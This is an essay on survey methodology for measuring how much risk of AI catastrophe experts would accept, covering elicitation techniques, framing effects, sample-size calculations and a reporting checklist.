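A yes-or-no question about one fixed level of risk is the easiest to answer and resembles the decision a regulator would face, but it shows only whether a person's threshold is above or below that level. Someone who votes no to superintelligence at a 10% risk of extinction might accept a 9% risk, or no risk at all.

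A researcher can learn more from yes-or-no questions by showing different risks to randomly chosen groups. Suppose 500 experts are divided into five groups of 100, which see risks of 10%, 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001%. If 30% approve at a 1% risk and 60% approve at 0.1%, the median threshold is between 0.1% and 1%. The method needs many respondents, since the share approving in a group of 100 has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. It also doesn't reveal any individual's threshold, so a researcher can't tell whether the people who forecast high risks are also the ones who accept little risk.

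Researchers can locate a respondent's threshold with a sequence of choices. For example, they might first ask whether the respondent would approve a project with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of catastrophe.

| Chance of success offered | Answer | Where the required chance of success must lie |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | No | Above 90% |
| 99% | Yes | Above 90%, up to 99% |
| 95% | No | Above 95%, up to 99% |
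| 97% | Yes | Above 95%, up to 97% |
| 96% | No | Above 96%, up to 97% |

After five answers, the researcher knows that the respondent accepts a 3% risk of catastrophe but not a 4% risk, and the respondent has not had to think of a number. The researcher should report this range instead of recording its midpoint, a 96.5% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

A more cautious respondent needs a different sequence. If she says no at 90%, halving the remaining risk with each question (95%, 97.5%, 98.75% and so on) takes ten more questions to reach 99.99%. Cutting the risk tenfold each time (99%, 99.9%, 99.99%) takes three. Once she says yes, follow-up questions can cover the risks between that answer and her last no.

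One careless answer can make the final result wrong. If the respondent in the table had clicked "yes" at 90% by mistake, she would have seen only questions about lower chances of success and could not have given her real answer. The survey should end with a check, such as "Your answers mean that you would approve the project at a 97% chance of success but not at 96%. Is that right?", and let her go back.

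### Two methods from medicine

Health researchers have long used sequences like this to learn how patients weigh treatments. In the *standard gamble*, an interviewer asks a patient to imagine living with an illness, such as severe arthritis, for the rest of her life. He then offers an imaginary treatment that will either cure her completely or kill her immediately. If she accepts a 95% chance of cure, he lowers the chance. If she then refuses at 70%, he raises it. He continues until she has no preference between the treatment and living with the illness.

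Suppose she reaches this point at an 85% chance of cure, so she would accept up to a 15% risk of death to escape the arthritis. On a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1, the researcher records the value of living with arthritis as 0.85. This reverses the expected-value calculation for AI projects, because the researcher starts from the required chance of success and works out the value of the alternative.

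The *threshold technique* compares two treatments. Suppose a patient's current drug leaves her in some pain, and a new one removes the pain but carries a 1% risk of a serious infection. The interviewer describes both and asks which she would choose. If she chooses the new drug, he raises its risk to 2%, then 4%, then 6%, and leaves everything else the same. If she switches back to her current drug at 6%, the highest risk she would accept is at least 4% and less than 6%. If she had preferred her current drug at the start, he would have lowered the new drug's risk until she changed her mind.

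The threshold technique is the better model for an AI survey. It measures the acceptable risk directly, without converting the answer into a value on a scale. It also requires a full description of the alternative. In the question about the panel, releasing the system now would correspond to the new drug, and the five-year delay to the current drug.

Neither method was designed for a gamble with other people's lives. When a patient refuses a 1% risk of death, her choice shows something about how she values her own life and health, but an expert who refuses a 1% risk of human extinction may simply object to imposing it on others. A researcher should therefore not use the standard gamble's calculation to infer how much the expert values a world without AI.

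### Starting values and search order

People's answers tend to stay close to the first number they consider, even an irrelevant one. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel numbered from 0 to 100 in front of participants. They asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then asked participants to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group whose wheel stopped at 10 and 45% in the group whose wheel stopped at 65.

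A starting value in a threshold survey could have a stronger effect than an arbitrary number, because respondents have reason to think the researcher chose it for its relevance. A 97% chance of success may seem like a demanding standard to someone who first sees 90%, but reckless to someone who first sees 99.999%.

The order of the later questions matters too. *The Effect of Search Procedures on Utility Elicitations* (Lenert et al., 1998) compared two computer programs that searched for a patient's point of indifference. One moved steadily in a single direction and the other jumped between high and low values, and they produced different answers. Other health researchers have found that versions of the standard gamble that should agree in theory give systematically different results.

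It is hard to predict whether AI experts would be more cautious if the survey raised the risk step by step or lowered it. Suppose an expert is undecided about risks between 1% and 5%. If the survey starts at zero and raises the risk, he might switch to "no" just above 1%, when he first feels unsure, or keep clicking "yes" out of habit until 5%. If it starts at 10% and lowers the risk, he might switch to "yes" just below 5% or keep clicking "no" until 1%. The survey should therefore randomize each respondent's starting value and offer "unsure" as an answer, to record the risks at which their doubt begins and ends.

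### Asking for a probability or an equivalent outcome

Most threshold questions fix the outcomes and ask for a probability. A researcher could instead fix the probability and ask for an equivalent outcome. Suppose an AI project has a 5% risk of killing everyone and would otherwise give everyone 40 more years of healthy life. The researcher would ask experts how many guaranteed extra years without the AI would be just as good as the project.

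A respondent might answer that ten guaranteed years are as good as a project with a 5% risk. If the researcher later asks for the highest risk at which she would choose the same project over those ten years, she should answer 5%.

Hershey and Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, tested people's consistency. They asked some participants the outcome question first and others the probability question, then later used each person's answer to construct the other question. They found serious mismatches in all four of their experiments. The size of the mismatch depended on how willing a person had been to take risks at first, and on whether the question was about gains or losses.

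Hershey and Schoemaker's preferred explanation is that people who have to name a probability take the guaranteed outcome as their starting point. In the AI example, the respondent may think of the ten guaranteed years as already hers. The project then looks like a chance to gain 30 years at the risk of losing her life and those ten years. If she is especially averse to losses, she might answer 2% instead of 5%. They also considered other explanations, including anchoring on earlier numbers and fear of regret, but none alone could account for the whole pattern.

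If this explanation is right, asking for the highest acceptable risk makes people more cautious than asking for an equivalent outcome, though the more tolerant answer is not necessarily the true one. The probability question is still better for a survey that will inform approval decisions, because regulators and developers would compare the answer with an estimated risk. An outcome question is most useful as a check on a small group of respondents.

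A related problem is that an expert who requires a 99.9% chance of success may be showing how much they like near-certainty, as well as how they compare success with catastrophe. In *Uncertainty Equivalents*, Andreoni and Sprenger (2011) found that people's choices fit expected-value reasoning well when every option was clearly uncertain, but that about 40% of participants departed from it near certainty. The best simple explanation was that people value certainty for its own sake.

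One remedy is to make both options uncertain. In the panel question, refusing the release leads to a delay, and an AI catastrophe could still happen afterwards. If the question gives that risk as 2%, respondents compare two gambles, and refusing no longer looks perfectly safe.

### Allowing people to refuse

If a survey requires a number, a person who thinks the question is illegitimate may enter 0%, leave the survey, or click "no" at every step of a sequence. After six "no" answers, the survey might record that she would accept only a risk below one in a million, although she never agreed to weigh the risk. The people in FRI's test who chose the lowest example may have had a similar problem, since they could express "extremely unlikely" only by copying a number.

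The survey can avoid this by offering several kinds of answer before it asks for a number or starts a sequence:

> Which of these is closest to your view?
>
> - I would want the panel to approve the release if the risk of catastrophe were low enough.
> - No risk of catastrophe above zero would be acceptable.
> - I would want the panel to refuse even if there were no risk of catastrophe.
> - I would want the panel to approve the release however high the risk of catastrophe.
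> - I reject the question.
> - I don't know.

Only people who choose the first option would continue to the question about numbers. The others should get one follow-up question, because people with different views can choose the same option.

A respondent who answers "no risk above zero" may mean none at all, or none large enough to worry about. Häggström, for example, would not object to a system with a risk of 10^−30. The survey could ask whether she would still refuse at a risk of one in a billion and, if she would accept it, record her exact threshold. It should ask this only once, since repeating the question with ever smaller numbers would look like an attempt to wear her down.

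The third option is for respondents who object to something other than the danger. They may think the panel has no authority to decide for everyone, or they may dislike a world in which AI does nearly all the work. Lowering the risk would never change their answer, so recording their threshold as zero would be misleading.

Taken literally, the answer "at any risk" means approving a release that is certain to cause a catastrophe. Most people who choose it probably mean any risk they consider realistic, or believe that refusal would lead to something equally bad. The survey could ask whether they would still approve at a 50% risk, and at 99%. It should also ask what they expect to happen if the panel refuses, because someone who expects another developer to ignore the panel is judging a different choice from someone who expects every developer to comply.

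People who reject the question should be able to explain why in their own words or, to save time, choose from a few suggested reasons. One person may believe that nobody can know the probability, another that no panel could fairly represent humanity, and a third that the five-year delay is unrealistic. A more realistic scenario might persuade the third person to answer, but not someone who objects to trading lives for benefits.

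The main drawback of these options is that a respondent with a vague but real threshold may choose "I don't know" to avoid thinking about it. The researcher can follow up by asking whether he would approve at a 10% risk and at a one in a million risk, which takes a few seconds. If he says no to the first and yes to the second, the researcher learns that his threshold lies between them without forcing him to invent a precise number.

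## Testing the wording and analysing the answers

Once a researcher has chosen the scenario, the unit and the form of the answer, she can interview a few experts and run a small pilot to find out whether they read the question as she intended. She can then compare different versions of the question in the main survey.

### Think-aloud interviews

In a think-aloud interview, a test respondent works through the survey while saying what they are thinking. AI Impacts tests its surveys this way, asking people what they think each question means and how they are working out an answer. Duke University's *Tipsheet Cognitive Interviews* (2024) suggests prompts such as "How did you decide on your answer?" For a threshold question, the interviewer could also ask "What did you imagine would happen if the panel refused?" and "Were you thinking of one system or all of them?"

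*Cognitive Interviewing*, a University of Michigan guide by Cibelli Hibben and de Jong, cites general advice to hold 5 to 15 interviews per round. It recommends at least two rounds, so that the researcher can test the corrections as well as the first draft.

Short imaginary cases can expose misunderstandings that respondents don't notice. In one test that Cibelli Hibben and de Jong describe, people read census instructions and then decided where to count a housekeeper who lives with her employers during the week and with her family at weekends. Only 36% gave the answer the instructions required. A threshold survey could use a case such as "Nine systems work safely for ten years and the tenth causes a catastrophe. Is this a success?" If the survey question is about all ten systems, anyone who says yes to this case has misread that question.

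Interviews have limits. People think harder in front of an interviewer than they would alone, and they rarely quit partway through. An interviewer who looks for a particular problem may also seem to find one that isn't there.

Researchers do not always fix the problems they find in their questions. Grace and colleagues say their question testing suggested that the 69-year gap between forecasts for tasks and occupations may exist because people include physical work when they think about occupations but not when they think about tasks. But AI Impacts keeps its questions almost identical so that it can compare results across years. A new threshold survey has no earlier results to match, so its designer can rewrite anything that confuses people.

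### The pilot and the order of questions

In a pilot, researchers send the real survey to a small part of the invitation list. In 2023, Grace and colleagues used two pilot groups, each with 5% of their email addresses (about 1,000 people), and offered $50 to one group only. Far more people responded in the paid group, so the team offered the payment to everyone.

A pilot also shows how people misuse the answer boxes. In the 2023 survey, some respondents typed a year such as 2033 where the researchers wanted a number of years. Another 196 gave probabilities that fell over time, although the chance that something has happened by a given year cannot be lower for a later year. In a threshold survey, the most likely mistake is answering on the wrong scale, such as typing "1" for a 1% risk when the question asks for the chance of success. An on-screen confirmation should catch this.

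Wording effects may already appear in pilot studies. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which covers the 2016 survey of AI researchers, reports that the choice between fixed years and fixed probabilities affected answers in both the pilots and the main survey.

Earlier questions can influence later ones too. In April 2023, the polling company YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race. It had just asked them about AI overtaking human intelligence and about a pause in AI development, and had mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. After feedback about the poll, YouGov asked 1,000 adult citizens a similar question without raising those subjects first. The results were almost the same, at 18% and 28%.

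The similar results suggest that the order made little difference, but YouGov changed several other things. The new poll listed eight other possible causes of extinction, and people who thought AI could not end humanity skipped the question about concern. Changes with opposite effects could have cancelled each other out.

YouGov tested the wording of its question about a pause by randomly giving people in the new poll one of three versions. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% when the question mentioned technology leaders' fears, and 60% when it also gave critics' replies. YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect. But with only about 330 people per version, mentioning the fears could have changed support by anything from −3 to +11 percentage points. The version that got 61% had got 69% in the earlier poll, a bigger difference than any between the three versions. Support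 can differ this much between polls even when the wording is the same, so a test of wording needs random assignment.

The safest order in a threshold survey is to ask people what risk they would accept, and then ask them to forecast the risk. If the forecast comes first, someone who forecasts a 10% risk may then pick a threshold that fits her existing support for, or opposition to, AI development.

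### Eight versions of one question

A *split-sample experiment* randomly gives respondents different versions of a question. The following scenario could test three changes of wording at once:

> Ten companies have each built an AI system that can do nearly all the work people now do. A panel chosen by most of the world's governments will either license all ten systems for ten years or refuse them all. It cannot withdraw the licences early. If it refuses, nobody may run such systems for five years, and the panel will then decide again. Assume that every system has the same risk of causing a catastrophe, that this risk is the same every year, and that the systems fail independently. If there is no catastrophe, the systems will *succeed*, and doctors will be able to cure most serious diseases.

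Everyone reads this scenario with the same definition of catastrophe, and only the final question differs. One version is "What is the highest risk of any one system causing a catastrophe in any one year at which you would want the panel to grant the licences?" Another is "What is the lowest chance of all ten systems succeeding for the whole ten years at which you would want the panel to grant the licences?"

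The question has eight versions, because each can be about risk or success, one system or all ten, and one year or all ten years. The table shows how an expert who accepts a 5% total risk should answer each version.

| What the answer covers | Highest risk | Lowest chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| One system, one year | 0.051% | 99.949% |
| One system, ten years | 0.51% | 99.49% |
| Ten systems, one year | 0.51% | 99.49% |
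| Ten systems, ten years | 5% | 95% |

The panel's decision and the benefits are the same in every version, so an expert who follows the assumptions has no reason to accept more total risk in one version than in another.

A *main effect* is the average difference one change makes across all versions of the others. To find the main effect of success wording, the researcher compares everyone who saw one of the four success versions with everyone who saw one of the four risk versions. An *interaction* means the effect of one change depends on another. For the invented results below, the researcher has converted every answer to a chance that all ten systems succeed for ten years. The results give the share of experts who require that chance to be at least 95%.

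| Invented results | Ten-year wording | One-year wording |
|---|---|---|
| Risk wording | 60% | 60% |
| Success wording | 50% | 20% |

Success wording lowers the share by 10 points when the question covers ten years and by 40 points when it covers one year. The main effect is the average of these, 25 points, and the interaction is the difference between them, 30 points. A real survey might find something similar, because experts may round 99.949% to 99%. An answer of 99% for one system in one year comes to a total risk of 63%.

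### How many experts the experiment needs

Suppose the researcher wants to detect a change from 40% to 60% in the share of experts who require at least a 95% chance of success. She wants an 80% chance of detecting a change this large if it exists (80% power), and at most a 5% chance of reporting an effect if there is none (5% significance). The number of people she needs in each compared group is

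n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4)]² / (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 97

The 1.96 comes from the significance level, the 0.84 from the power, and the two 0.5s from the average of 40% and 60%. Detecting a change half as large, from 40% to 50%, would take about 390 people per group.

The experiment needs 194 people, or about 24 per version, to test all three main effects. Twenty-four per version is enough because every respondent counts in every comparison. For example, someone who saw "highest risk, one system, one year" belongs to the risk group, the one-system group and the one-year group.

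Detecting interactions takes far more respondents than detecting main effects, because the researcher has to compare differences that are themselves uncertain. A 20-point interaction between two changes takes about four times as many respondents, or roughly 780. One between all three changes takes about 3,100, more than the 2,778 who answered the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The 166 participants in the survey by Schuett and colleagues would not quite be enough to detect the main effects.

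With only 60 experts, the researcher should test a single change in wording. Even then, a comparison of two groups of 30 can reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a change from 32% to 68%.

The eight versions allow seven tests, three of main effects and four of interactions. Even if wording had no effect, there would be about a 30% chance that at least one test was significant at the 5% level. The researcher should therefore choose her main comparison and publish the plan before collecting answers, as Grace and colleagues did with theirs.

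### Converting the answers before comparing them

Raw answers to the eight versions are in different units, so a gap between them may be justified. To tell whether wording caused a gap, the researcher must first convert every answer to the same unit, such as the total risk from all ten systems over ten years.

The next table shows two invented surveys. In each survey, one group of 100 experts gave a risk per year for all ten systems together, and another group of 100 gave a total for ten years. Each figure in the table is the answer of 20 experts.

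| Invented data | Answers | Median |
|---|---|---|
| **Survey A**, per year | 0.01%, 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% | 0.1% |
| Converted to ten years | 0.1%, 0.5%, 1.0%, 4.9%, 9.6% | 1.0% |
| **Survey A**, ten years | 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5%, 10% | 1% |
| **Survey B**, per year | 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% | 0.5% |
| Converted to ten years | 0.5%, 1.0%, 4.9%, 9.6%, 18.3% | 4.9% |
| **Survey B**, ten years | 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5%, 10% | 1% |

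In Survey A, the raw medians differ tenfold, but the gap disappears after conversion to the same time period. The experts gave smaller numbers for one year because a shorter period carries less risk, so there is no sign of a framing effect.

In Survey B, the per-year group appears to accept half as much risk as the ten-year group, but almost five times as much once its answers are converted to ten-year totals. In the per-year group, 40% of experts accept a total risk above 5%, compared with 20% in the ten-year group. With 100 experts in each group, a gap this large would arise by chance in only about one in 500 surveys, so the wording probably influenced the answers.

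Converting per-year answers to ten-year totals can also create a small artificial gap between the two groups' answers. In Survey A, 80% of each group accepts a total risk of at most 5%. If the researcher counted only answers *below* 5%, the per-year group would stay at 80% while the ten-year group fell to 60%, only because 0.5% a year converts to 4.9%. She should not choose a cut-off that separates such similar answers.

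If answers to different wordings still differ after conversion, the difference shows a framing effect only if respondents accepted the scenario's assumptions. For example, respondents might be told that ten systems fail independently, and give a median accepted risk of 1% both for one system and for all ten together. These answers conflict if respondents assumed independent failures, but they agree if respondents ignored the instruction and imagined all ten systems failing together. The researcher should calculate the total risk under both assumptions and ask respondents afterwards which one they made.

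### Medians, zeros and missing answers

A few high answers can dominate a mean. If 99 experts accept a 0.1% risk and one accepts 50%, the mean is 0.6%, six times what almost everyone accepts. Forecasts have the same problem. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), 377 members of the public answered one question with a date. The median was 2050 and the mean 2118, although three-quarters of the answers were 2070 or earlier.

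The median is also about the highest risk that would win half the votes if the experts voted on projects of increasing risk. In the ten-year group of Survey A, a majority would approve a total risk of 1%. If approval required four-fifths of the votes, the limit would be 0.5%. Reporting the share of respondents who would accept each level of risk lets readers apply other voting rules.

These shares are easiest to read with risk plotted on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the risk by ten. On an ordinary scale from 0% to 100%, thresholds of 0.1% and one in a million would appear at almost the same point. A logarithmic scale cannot show zero, so a chart should show the share who accept no risk as a separate bar.

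The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the answers, requires replacing each zero with a tiny number, and the result depends on which number the researcher picks. If 20 of 100 experts answer zero, replacing their answers with one in a billion instead of one in 100,000 makes the geometric mean more than six times lower. The median doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on the order of the answers, and zero is the lowest.

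AI Impacts suspects that many people who forecast 0% or 1% in its surveys meant a tiny fraction of a percent. It reasonably argues that this rounding does not affect its median forecast of 5%. But the median threshold for acceptable risk may be 1% or lower, so the same rounding could change the main result. An answer of 0% or 100% may also come from a misunderstanding. Grace and colleagues got more of these answers than they expected when they asked how much slower AI progress would have been with half the funding, computing power or other inputs, and suspected that some people had misread the question.

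Refusals can hide a framing effect or create a false one, so a report should count them separately for each version of the question. Suppose 100 experts see the risk wording and another 100 see the success wording. With the risk wording, 10 refuse to give a number, and 54 of the other 90 require at least a 95% chance of success. With the success wording, 30 refuse, and 42 of the other 70 require at least 95%. Both shares are 60% of those who answered, so the wording seems to make no difference. But if everyone who refused would have required at least 95%, the shares of all 100 experts would be 64% for the risk wording and 72% for the success wording. If none of them would have, the shares would be 54% and 42%. The report should give these limits as well as the 60%.

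Some experts refuse to answer only because the survey lacks a suitable option. In *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, a study of two flame retardants, the experts wanted to answer "I don't know" or "out of my expertise" but could choose only "very low confidence". They considered the distinction very important.

### Asking again, and asking why

People may change their answers even when the wording stays the same. To measure this, the researcher can contact respondents again two weeks later and randomly give half of them the same version and half a different one. If answers typically change by a factor of three with the same wording and by a factor of four with new wording, most of the change comes from unstable opinions. If they hardly change with the same wording but change tenfold with new wording, the wording is the main cause. People who remember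 their first answer may repeat it to seem consistent, so the comparison probably understates both kinds of change.

Respondents' reasons can show whether people who give similar numbers hold the same view. One expert might accept a 0.1% risk because she expects delay to make AI much safer, and another because he thinks no panel may impose a larger risk on everyone. The survey should ask for reasons after recording the number. Two people who don't know which version of the question each respondent saw should then sort the reasons into categories.

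Cibelli Hibben and de Jong warn that people have limited insight into why they hold an attitude, and that asking them why can change their answers. The reasons respondents give are therefore better evidence of how they read the question than of what caused their answers. For example, a respondent who writes "another company would build it anyway" has not accepted the rule that nobody may run such systems after a refusal.

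### What to borrow from expert elicitation

*Expert elicitation* is a set of methods for obtaining careful probability estimates from experts when data are scarce. In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, Morgan (2014) discusses how to refine and repeatedly test the questions. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, a talk partly based on that paper, he says that showing the range of experts' judgements is generally better than combining them. If the experts rely on very different scientific models, the combined answer may not represent anyone's view.

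*Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) compares five elicitation methods used in health care. The methods differ mainly in how experts interact and how the researcher combines their answers.

| Method | What happens |
|---|---|
| Sheffield (SHELF) | Experts answer individually, then discuss their answers with a facilitator and try to agree |
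| Modified Delphi | Experts see anonymous summaries of one another's answers and revise their own, without discussion |
| Cooke's | Experts also answer test questions with known answers, and the most accurate get more weight |
| IDEA | Experts answer individually, may discuss the results, then answer individually again, and the researcher averages the final answers |
| Medical Research Council | Experts answer individually, and the researcher averages their answers with equal weights |

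All these methods are for questions of fact. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, explicitly exclude value judgements from their advice and require questions whose answers someone could in principle check. Nobody can check an acceptable-risk threshold, so Cooke's test questions cannot show whose threshold deserves more weight.

The usual number of experts is also unsuitable for questions about thresholds. Hanea and colleagues report that five to 12 people are enough for a fairly stable average estimate, but a panel that small could easily leave out a common moral view. Morgan chooses experts to cover all the major perspectives, which suits thresholds better, as long as the researcher does not present the share of the panel giving each answer as the share in the whole profession.

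Discussion between rounds is useful because thresholds depend partly on facts. An expert may learn that she misread the alternative, or hear an argument about consent that she had not considered. But she may also move towards the group because a famous colleague spoke first. Soares and colleagues warn that methods that seek consensus can artificially narrow the range of answers. This is a bigger problem for thresholds than for forecasts, because lasting disagreement about values is a legitimate result to report.

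The IDEA sequence, without its final averaging, is the best model for a threshold survey. Each expert would answer privately, discuss the anonymous answers and reasons with the others, and then answer privately again. The researcher should publish both sets of answers but use only the first to measure framing effects, because the experts' answers are no longer independent once they have talked to one another.

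The evidence for any of these choices is limited. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* found that almost all the available methods have little empirical support, even for questions of fact.

### A reporting checklist

Researchers often omit what readers need to judge experts' answers. Soares and colleagues cite a review of 25 company submissions to the British body that assesses new medicines. Of these, 23 used expert judgement, but only four assessments gave specific details such as the questionnaire. A report on acceptable-risk thresholds should include:

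- the invitation and the full text of every version, including definitions, answer options, on-screen conversions and the order of questions
- how the researchers chose the experts, how many they invited, and how many saw and answered each version
- what the interviews and the pilot revealed, and what the researchers changed as a result
- the analysis plan they published in advance, and any departures from it
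- the original answers in their original units, with a list of corrections and exclusions
- the common unit, the conversion formula, and the results under other plausible assumptions about shared failures
- the median and the share of respondents who would accept each level of risk, separately for each wording
- the number who answered 0% or 100%, rejected the question, or didn't know, also separately for each wording
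- the size of each main effect with its margin of error, and which interactions the survey was too small to test
- answers before and after any discussion, how much they changed on repeat questioning, and the reasons respondents gave
- each respondent's forecast alongside their threshold, in an anonymous data file that other researchers can reanalyse
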